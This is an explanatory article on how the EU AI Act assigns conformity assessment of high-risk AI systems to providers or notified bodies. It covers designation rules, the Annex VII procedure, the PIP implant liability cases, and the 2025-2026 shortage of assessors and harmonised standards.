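# Notified bodies and third-party conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

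## Which AI systems need an outside assessor: the choice made between 2021 and 2024

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or cameras that identify people by their faces. The provider of such a system is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Before the system goes on sale or into use, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Most providers carry out the assessment themselves, under a procedure called internal control. For some biometric systems and some regulated products, an independent assessor, called a notified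 body, must take part. The EU took this arrangement from its rules on toys, lifts and machines.

### How the EU checks products

Much of EU product law follows a common template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers write the requirements in general terms, such as that a machine must not endanger the people who use it. European standards organisations then draft technical specifications that engineers can work to. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a specification, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a manufacturer following it meets the matching legal requirements. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them must prove in some other way that it meets the requirements.

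After the conformity assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it anywhere in the single market. No public authority approves the product first, but national market surveillance authorities police products once they are on sale. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the AI Act follows the same pattern, so regulators do not authorise high-risk systems individually.

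The amount of outside checking required before CE marking depends on the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's national accreditation body, explains that the template contains eight modules, lettered A to H, from which each product law picks. Under Module A, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, while Module B involves a notified body. Notified bodies are typically private organisations hired by the manufacturer. They are called "notified" because a member state designates them and notifies them to the European Commission. The preferred proof of their competence is accreditation, a formal confirmation by a national accreditation body that an assessor can do a given task.

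### Carrying the system over to AI

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed applying this system to AI. The proposal covered both AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to outside assessment and stand-alone software that mainly endangers fundamental rights. In the adopted Act, Annex I lists the product laws concerned and Annex III lists the stand-alone uses.

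For products, the Commission kept the existing procedures and added the AI requirements to what the notified body already checks, which spares manufacturers two parallel assessments. For stand-alone systems, which had no existing procedures, it chose checks by the provider and strong enforcement after sale, except for remote biometric identification. It reasoned that the sector was very innovative, regulation was at an early stage, and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Notified bodies would need time to build capacity. The Commission also wanted to keep burdens down, although it estimated that verification would cost a supplier only €3,000 to €7,500, compared with about €170,000 for an average high-risk system.

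Parliament and the member states kept this design. They reasoned, according to the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, that third-party assessment outside products should stay limited "at least in an initial phase of application" because certifiers' current experience is in product safety and the risks are different in nature. People who certify machinery know how it can injure someone, but they have had less practice judging whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly.

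In 2021 the exception covered only the remote identification of persons, but the legislators widened it in the adopted recital to AI systems for biometrics in general. The recital does not explain why biometrics should be the only stand-alone use treated more strictly.

### Article 43 as adopted

The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the 2024 version of the resulting rules. A provider's assessment route depends mainly on why its system counts as high-risk.

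Biometric systems come under point 1 of Annex III. Statewatch's *Annex I* page, a reprint of that list, gives three kinds: remote biometric identification, categorisation of people by sensitive or protected attributes, and emotion recognition. Software that merely confirms that someone is who they claim to be falls outside remote identification. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body. The same goes for common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards. The provider loses the choice, and must use a notified body, in any of these cases:

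- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them;
- a harmonised standard carries a published restriction, in which case the duty extends only to the restricted part.

A detailed public standard can therefore replace an outside assessor. Until such a standard or common specifications exist, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body.

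Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For systems in these areas, the provider follows internal control, whether or not standards exist. It may hire a private auditor, but the legal procedure is still self-assessment. The list of uses within these areas is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Before any conformity assessment, a provider can also decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

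AI in products is assessed under the laws that cover those products. An AI system is high-risk on this ground only if a product covered by one of the Annex I laws must undergo third-party assessment and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The product's notified body then checks the AI requirements as part of its usual assessment. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. These rules apply to the laws in Section A of Annex I. For the laws in Section B, such as those on vehicles, the AI requirements take effect only through later changes to the laws themselves.

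Jacobs and colleagues find a gap in this borrowed classification. Most custom-made medical devices, even in the higher risk classes, need no notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation. An AI safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk on this ground, so neither the substantive requirements nor the outside check applies. The 2021 critics of the draft had already warned that adding AI can make a harmless product riskier, which a classification based on the product without AI cannot reflect.

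The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026, rewrote paragraph 3 of Article 43. The marked-up text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page shows no changes to the paragraphs on Annex III systems, modifications or the Commission's powers.

### What a provider does under internal control

Annex VI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page, requires the provider to make three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also verifies that the design and development process, and the arrangements for monitoring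 the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then draws up the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outsider has to read the file unless an authority later asks for it. Under the notified-body procedure set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, by contrast, an assessor examines the documentation and the quality management system, and keeps that system under surveillance.

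A system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, even if the current user keeps using it and nobody resells it. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, a provider that turns an exam-marking tool into one for selecting job applicants would need a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The scope of this exception therefore depends largely on how broadly the provider drafts that description.

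The Commission can tighten the regime without a new law. Article 43(5) allows it to update the two procedures in light of technical progress, and Article 43(6) allows it to bring systems in points 2 to 8 under all or part of the notified-body procedure. In doing so it must consider how well internal control prevents or minimises harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power corresponds to the "initial phase" in the recital. However, points 2 to 8 create no compulsory work for notified bodies, so firms have little reason to build the capacity that the Commission must consider before it can create such work.

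### Four systems, four routes

The routes are easier to see side by side.

| System | Place in the Act | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Annex III, point 4(a) | The provider |
| Remote face identification for a stadium | Annex III, point 1(a) | A notified body of the provider's choice; the provider itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
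| The same system for the police | Annex III, point 1(a) | As for the stadium, except that the market surveillance authority acts as notified body |
| X-ray-reading software in a device that needs a notified body | Annex I, Section A | The device's notified body |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies software that screens CVs and ranks candidates as clearly high-risk recruitment AI. The European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot lower the classification simply by requiring a human recruiter to take the final decision. Human involvement can help show that a tool qualifies for the exemption for preparatory tasks, but a tool that profiles candidates cannot use that exemption.

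At the stadium, two systems with similar software can be classified differently depending on where the cameras are. In the examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, cameras in the walls or ceiling that help identify offenders after an incident are high-risk, because visitors play no active part. A face check at the entrance against a list of banned people is not remote identification, because people step in front of the camera to get in.

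If the provider sells the remote system to the police, it may no longer choose a notified body. The market surveillance authority takes that role instead, as it does for systems sold to immigration and asylum authorities. EU institutions have their own designated authority. This keeps private assessors away from police systems, but it also makes the same body responsible for assessing the system and supervising it afterwards.

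The notified body that must assess the X-ray software under the Medical Devices Regulation also checks it against the AI Act's requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second assessor. The body can do this only if its notification covered certain of the Act's conditions on independence and competence.

### The argument over self-assessment

Objections came within two months of the proposal. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2021), the board of European data protection authorities and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, asked that third parties always assess high-risk AI systems before they reach the market. They also wanted compliance with data protection law to be a precondition for the CE marking. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, asked more narrowly for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and for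 stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks. Providers that assess their own systems have the most room to be lenient when the criteria are vague.

Jacobs and colleagues add a technical objection. A system that keeps learning may get worse in use, and feedback from its own outputs may make it steadily more biased. If the model is opaque, a single inspection of the product establishes little. It matters more how the organisation behind it handles unexpected behaviour, and whether anyone checks over time that it follows its own procedures. Internal control includes only one assessment of the quality management system and has no equivalent of the notified body's continuing surveillance. Jacobs and colleagues accredit assessors for a living, so they may be expected to value outside assessment, but the difference between the two annexes is in the text of the Act.

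These objections matter because of how much internal control covers. Providers can rely on their own assessment to market tools that assess whether a person is likely to offend or reoffend (Annex III, point 6) and tools that help officials examine asylum applications (point 7). A smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood, however, may need assessment by a notified body.

The Commission's main reply was that a duty to use outside assessors protects nobody if competent assessors do not exist. The later shortage of notified bodies suggests that this concern was real. The Commission also argued that providers using internal checks would still have to document full compliance, run quality and risk management, monitor their systems after sale and register stand-alone systems in an EU database. Notified bodies also have conflicting interests. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised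 the reliance on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess.

The capacity argument justifies a delay better than a permanent exemption. The reply about enforcement after sale is weaker, because it depends on authorities having enough staff. In 2021 the Commission estimated that supervision would require 1 to 25 extra full-time posts per member state. Neither side can yet show how well internal control works under the Act, because the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties.

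### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe a small practical trial in which they assessed their own facial emotion recognition system. It was a rebuilt version of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression. They used the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a structured questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They examined reliability and fairness, but lacked the time to examine other dimensions that also carried medium risk.

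The starting model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy, but testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even spread over four options would give. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, just below the four-option maximum of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). The training data had no demographic labels, so nobody could have checked it for fairness.

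The researchers enlarged the network, added a dataset and labelled the images by gender, race and age group. Accuracy on the test data rose to 68.19%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The gap between women and men was 3.56 percentage points, and the widest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points. They therefore concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

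The exercise improved the system and exposed a fault that the earlier documentation had hidden. That matters for Annex VI, under which the provider judges compliance by examining documentation. But the results also show how much discretion a self-assessor has. Accuracy for people over 70 was 45.61%, well below the overall minimum and more than 22 points behind the younger groups. The researchers reported this openly, explaining that they could find no more training data and that older people were not the installation's main audience. They still passed the system on fairness, but added that the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other deployments. If the 78.7% is an average over all predictions, the new model's confidence is also higher than its accuracy warrants. An outside assessor might have accepted both points, but the researchers would have had to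 justify them to someone else first.

Autischer and colleagues do not present the result as legal conformity. The harmonised standards were still in preparation, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither such a standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a compliant quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. Emotion recognition falls under point 1 of Annex III, so Article 43(1) requires the provider to use a notified body when there are no harmonised standards or common specifications.

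## What a notified body must be and how it assesses a system

Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act govern how member states appoint and supervise notified bodies. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. That is well before the duties on providers begin.

### The authority that appoints assessors

Every member state needs at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 28* page, the authority must have no conflict of interest with the bodies it supervises, and it may not carry out conformity assessments or sell consultancy. Officials who assess an applicant may not decide on its notification. The authority also needs enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology,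 AI and law, including fundamental rights.

A member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which already judges laboratories and certifiers. It may also divide the role among several authorities. Before its implementing law of July 2026, Germany by default let the authorities that notify assessors under existing product laws do the same for AI. The Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, notified assessors for radio equipment.

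### From application to public list

A company that wants to assess face-identification software, for example, applies to the notifying authority of its home member state. Article 29 requires the application to describe the assessment activities, the modules and the types of AI system for which the company claims competence (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The company attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it must supply all the evidence the authority needs to check and keep monitoring its compliance with Article 31. A company that is already a notified body under another EU law may reuse its existing documents, and the 2026 amendment added a single application for some of these bodies.

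The Act does not specify an accreditation standard. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The association reasoned that an Annex VII assessment goes beyond auditing a management system, because the assessor also examines technical documentation. Its preference is not legally binding.

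If the authority finds that the company qualifies, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. The company may start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if the notification relies on evidence other than an accreditation certificate. If one of them objects, the Commission consults the member states concerned and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

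These periods cover only the last step. Articles 28 to 30 set no deadline for the national authority's own assessment, and accreditation also takes time, so an appointment can be slow even when the objection period is short.

The Commission gives each notified body an identification number and publishes a list of the bodies and the activities each is notified to perform. The number appears after the CE marking on the systems a body has assessed. Assessors outside the EU can do the same work only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the requirements of Article 31 or an equivalent standard.

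### Independence, secrecy and staff

Article 31 sets the substantive conditions for notified bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

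A notified body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, whoever the provider is. They also may not represent companies that do these things or take on work, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their judgement. A firm therefore cannot advise a provider on how to pass an assessment and then carry out that assessment.

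This makes recruitment harder, because many of the people who know most about testing AI systems build them. Article 31 sets no waiting period for an engineer who leaves a provider to join a notified body. Instead, the body has a general duty to document and apply procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout the organisation.

The body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also needs enough in-house expertise to evaluate any work that outside parties do for it. Staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authorities of the member state where they work. The body must also meet cybersecurity requirements, which matter because a provider may have to give the assessor access to its training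 data and even its model. The body must have liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself.

A notified body may subcontract specific tasks, such as a laboratory test, only if the provider agrees. The subcontractor must meet the same Article 31 conditions, and the notified body remains fully responsible for the work. The notified body must tell the notifying authority about the subcontract and keep the relevant documents available for five years after the subcontract ends.

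### When a body loses its designation

A notifying authority that has good reason to think a body no longer qualifies, or is neglecting its duties, must investigate without delay and give the body a chance to respond. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can investigate too. If it finds that a body does not qualify and the member state fails to act, the Commission may itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation, which limits the damage a lenient national authority can do.

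The provider learns of the decision within 10 days. If the notified body should never have issued the provider's certificate, the notifying authority must require the body to suspend or withdraw it. Other certificates remain valid for nine months after the body's designation is withdrawn if the authority in the provider's home state confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for the system in writing and completes its assessment within 12 months. The home authority may extend the nine months in steps of three months, up to 12 months in total.

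A notified body that plans to close must give a year's notice, and its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it closes if another body agrees to take them over. These arrangements all depend on another body having the right scope and enough time. If only one body can assess a provider's type of system, the provider could lose its certificate through no fault of its own when that body closes.

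### An Annex VII assessment, step by step

Suppose the door-entry certifier has its notification and a provider of face-identification software hires it. The provider first submits its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each. The provider also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The certifier judges whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision. If the provider later wants to change the quality management system, it must tell the certifier, which decides whether the change calls for a reassessment.

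The provider submits the technical documentation for the particular system in a separate application. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover, among other things, the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the training data, the test methods, and signed test reports. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

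Besides reviewing documents, the notified body gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, including remotely, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. For face identification software, it could run the system on photographs that were not used to develop it and count the false matches, which requires no access to the model's internal parameters.

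The assessor may inspect the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to judge conformity, all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, and it has made a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Annex VII does not specify who settles a dispute over whether the other means are insufficient, but the assessor has some leverage because it can refuse a certificate if the evidence is insufficient.

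If the system conforms, the assessor issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise, the assessor must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. Retraining is costly, so providers have good reason to involve an assessor before training is complete. However, the assessor cannot advise them, because that would be consultancy.

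After certification, the assessor carries out periodic audits of the quality management system and may visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. It may retest certified systems during these audits but does not have to. The European Commission's text of Annex VII sets no interval between audits and does not mention unannounced visits. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the assessor decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

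For Annex I products, the Act as adopted added only this procedure's steps on data, further tests, model access and retraining to the existing product checks. Jacobs and colleagues point out that several of the product-law modules involve no audit of the quality management system. The 2026 amendment added that audit.

A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product. The provider can have it extended for further periods of up to the same length, each after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Providers must be able to appeal against a notified body's decisions.

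### What an assessor can measure

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and effective human oversight, and someone has to turn such phrases into checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic attempt to do this. It groups the legal duties under eleven headings, breaks each into smaller requirements and matches these to verification methods from standards, audit manuals and research. It labels each method as a control, which checks a process or document, or a test, which produces evidence about how the system behaves, and records whether the method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

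Of the 66 methods in their tables, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Five of the tests check robustness and accuracy, for example by exposing the system to extreme loads, attacking it deliberately, or comparing its confidence with its performance. That comparison is directly relevant to the emotion-recognition trial by Autischer and colleagues, whose improved model seemed overconfident. Two more tests check for gaps in the data and for unequal results across protected groups.

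None of the seven methods for assessing human oversight is a test. They include confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. None measures how often a supervisor notices a wrong output, which is arguably what people most want to know.

The proportions reflect the researchers' choices as well as the law. The researchers describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and it includes items, such as an independent ethics committee, that a notified body doesn't need to look for. Some of the methods they call tests involve only checking whether the provider has carried out a test. More importantly, the tables give no pass marks. An assessor can calculate the difference in error rates between women and men, but the Act sets no threshold to compare it with.

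Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Their work showed how to organise evidence for a real system, but vehicle law belongs to Section B of Annex I, so the software would not go through Annex VII. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, should help more directly. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, it sets out assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Until assessors have a common method, two competent bodies could reach different conclusions about the same system.

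### Paid by the firm it assesses

Because assessors have this discretion, it matters who pays them. The provider of a biometric system chooses and pays its notified body, and may pick any with the right scope. A body with a reputation for refusing certificates could lose clients to a more lenient one. Renewals every four or five years give the body another reason to keep a client happy. Article 31 requires independence and impartiality but has no specific rule on fees or on how a body pays its assessors, so only the general duty of impartiality restricts bonuses for bringing in repeat business.

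The Act makes it harder for a provider to look for a more favourable notified body. A provider cannot honestly submit the same application to two bodies at once. A body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must inform its notifying authority and the other notified bodies, so the next body the provider approaches will know about the decision. That body may still reach a different view, but it would have to defend that view if the authority asked to see the file.

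Internal control, the usual alternative, is arguably worse than assessment by a notified body, because no outside authority has vetted the people who judge the system. Public assessors, such as the market surveillance authorities that assess police systems, would not depend on fees, but the state would have to find and pay the experts. As long as notified bodies are scarce, a single client also has less power over its assessor than it would in a crowded market.

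None of this removes the conflict. How much it matters depends on what the assessor must check regardless of its client's preferences, and medical devices offer a well-documented precedent for this.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that audited PIP's quality system. Jeanneaud (2013) reported in *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal (Update)* that the scandal emerged in 2010, after doctors noticed unusually high rupture rates, and involved some 300,000 women.

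Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical devices directive of the time required of a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that such a body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. Once it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the end users of the devices, but left national law to determine when those users could claim damages.

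French courts disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have done. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports the company's position that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to test the implants. France's supreme court reopened the matter in October 2018, when the company, as quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), called the fraud "undetectable". DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that the company should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The judges ordered damages for more than 13,000 women.

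Three months later, the Paris appeal court also found negligence, as Protard and Lough reported in *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). But it dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The disputes returned to the supreme court, which issued four more decisions in May 2023.

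The case shows how much a manufacturer can hide from an assessor that mainly examines procedures, and that a narrow reading of the assessor's duties can allow it to look no further. The case does not prove that fees made the assessor lenient, since PIP was deceiving it and the courts disagreed over which checks the assessor had to make.

Annex VII is stricter than the directive was under the 2017 ruling, since the assessor must examine the system's documentation and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. But a dishonest provider with convincing test reports might never trigger those extra tests, and an assessor that wants to keep its client has a reason to accept the provider's tests without much scrutiny.

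The gap is wider after certification. PIP committed fraud by documenting one product and selling another, and an AI provider could similarly have one version of its software certified and supply customers with a different one. Comparing the two versions would be the equivalent of comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implants, but Annex VII leaves retesting to the assessor's discretion and relies on the provider to report changes. Mandatory spot checks on systems in use would address this more directly than another general clause on impartiality.

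Under the Act, a notified body that breaches its duties on independence, competence, subcontracting or the conduct of assessments can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*; Springlex, *Article 99 Penalties*). Providers that give a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*, 2024).

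Fines do not compensate people harmed by a wrongly certified system, and Articles 28 to 39 give them no claim of their own against the assessor. Under the reasoning of the 2017 ruling, national law would probably again determine whether they have one. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a notified body may not be able to rely on a manufacturer's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it. That risk gives assessors a financial reason to be strict, and their compulsory insurance should cover a successful claim. But someone wrongly identified by a certified camera system would first have to find out that the software was at fault, then prove what the assessor should have noticed.

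## The shortage of notified bodies from August 2025 to December 2026

An assessment under Annex VII requires a designated notified body. In April 2026, eight months after the rules on designation took effect, Nannini and colleagues reported that the EU had none for AI as of early that year. A first designation would appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, but no later official count has been found. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, thought in May that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, so the total was probably still close to zero in December 2026.

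### The national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. In early 2025, only three of the 27 had designated both, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national plans, found most governments behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, or had announced a choice without putting it into law. Six weeks after the deadline, Ireland described itself as one of the few countries that were fully ready, Euronews (2025) reported.

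On 17 June 2026, a country-by-country survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, showed nine member states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had partial arrangements, in which the notifying authority was at best a proposal, and six had neither authority. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy had a notifying authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, but that list is a poor guide to notified bodies because the contact points are market surveillance authorities.

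Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, later counted 28 notifying authorities in September 2026 across the member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The number of countries with an authority is much lower because some have several. Finland and Ireland have four each, and Slovenia has five. The count also includes authorities that do not yet appear in the Commission's records.

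Germany, home of the certifiers TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, was among the late countries. On 10 February 2026 its cabinet adopted a bill that would make the Bundesnetzagentur both notifying authority and market surveillance authority. In June the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament, and it became law in July, almost a year after the deadline. Until then, Germany relied on the authorities for existing product laws, so an assessor of radio equipment had somewhere to apply, but an assessor of face-identification software had no obvious authority to go to because that software has no product law of its own.

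### Why so few assessors are ready

When a country sets up its authorities late, every later step is delayed. Team-NB's position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025) explains that a notified body can formally apply for designation only once its country has an implementing law, and that the procedure then takes more time. Team-NB predicted that this would probably leave too few designated bodies when the duties for medical devices began, then scheduled for August 2027.

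This cannot be the whole explanation, because Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and Italy's in October 2025, yet neither country had designated a notified body by early 2026. Part of the reason may be that a company has to apply in its home country, and few large certifiers are based in the countries that were ready.

Assessors also did not know which procedure they would have to follow. They can seek a full designation under the AI Act, which Team-NB understands as meant mainly for Annex III systems, or extend a designation they already hold under a product law. Medical-device authorities use codes to record which technologies a body may assess, and Team-NB wanted them to widen the existing software codes to cover the AI Act's requirements. It considered this faster than a full designation but was concerned that some discussions were moving towards ruling it out. IPEX,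 the information exchange of the EU's parliaments, still listed guidelines on assessors' competences and on the designation procedure as planned.

Notified bodies also have trouble hiring. At a 2025 conference covered in *Euro Convergence*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, Sarah Mathew of the British certifier BSI said that everyone was struggling to find data scientists and machine-learning experts. Certifiers compete with other employers for them, and she expected costs to rise. BSI had been recruiting since March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the Act. Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD described hiring software and AI specialists and then teaching them about medical devices. They need this training because an assessor of X-ray software must understand both how a model can fail and what a missed tumour means for the patient. Article 31's ban on involvement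 in building or marketing high-risk systems makes hiring harder still.

A certifier must pay to hire and train these specialists long before they bring in any revenue, because it needs them to qualify for designation and can't charge for AI Act assessments until it has qualified. Keeping up their formal qualifications is also a running cost, which Team-NB says has risen considerably.

The investment will pay off only if there is enough demand, and many notified bodies seem unconvinced that there will be. Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips told the same conference that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act. He took this to mean that many bodies were hesitating and that the field would consolidate. His reading is plausible, but the figure is second-hand and dates from 2025, and Cobbaert, as a customer, wants plenty of assessors to choose from.

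Certifiers have reason to hesitate, because the scope of the Act depends on terms such as "AI system" and "safety component", which Team-NB complained were open to several readings. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so that software meant only for convenience or better performance does not count merely because it is inside a regulated product. A certifier that had planned for the broader reading would have hired too many people. The amendment also postponed the duties on providers, which delays certifiers' first fees.

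### Late standards create more work

The delay in writing standards makes the shortage of assessors worse for biometric systems, because Article 43(1) doesn't let providers use internal control until the standards are ready. If they had been ready, a maker of emotion-recognition software could have assessed its own system instead of waiting for a notified body.

Some Annex I products have the same problem. Certain product laws let manufacturers follow harmonised standards instead of hiring a notified body. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the 2026 amendment, confirms that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not remove this option. However, the option is mostly unusable until standards also cover the AI requirements.

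The drafting is in the hands of a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. It missed its original target of 2025, as Autischer and colleagues note. Nannini and colleagues describe seven main drafts:

| Draft standard | Subject | Stage in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft |
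| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Working draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Working draft |

During the public enquiry, outsiders can comment on a draft standard and national standards bodies vote on it. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. In early December, it was still unclear whether they would meet that target. The amendment's preamble, from July, cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

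Even a standard finished on time does not help a provider until the Official Journal cites it. The most advanced draft, prEN 18286, would not be enough by itself because it covers the provider's organisation, while the choice in Article 43(1) depends on standards for the AI system itself, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Biometric providers therefore have to wait for the slower drafts.

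Assessments also take longer without standards, because the provider and the assessor have to agree on what good practice is before they can discuss whether the provider followed it. Team-NB did not think the lack of standards was an insurmountable problem, since an assessor can judge a product against the state of the art, but it expected extra costs for both developers and assessors.

Late standards increase the number of biometric providers that need a notified body, but much of this compulsory work could disappear once the standards arrive. A certifier that invests in this market would have to recover the cost of its specialists within an unpredictable period, or hope that providers will pay for an outside assessment they no longer need.

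### What the notified bodies asked for

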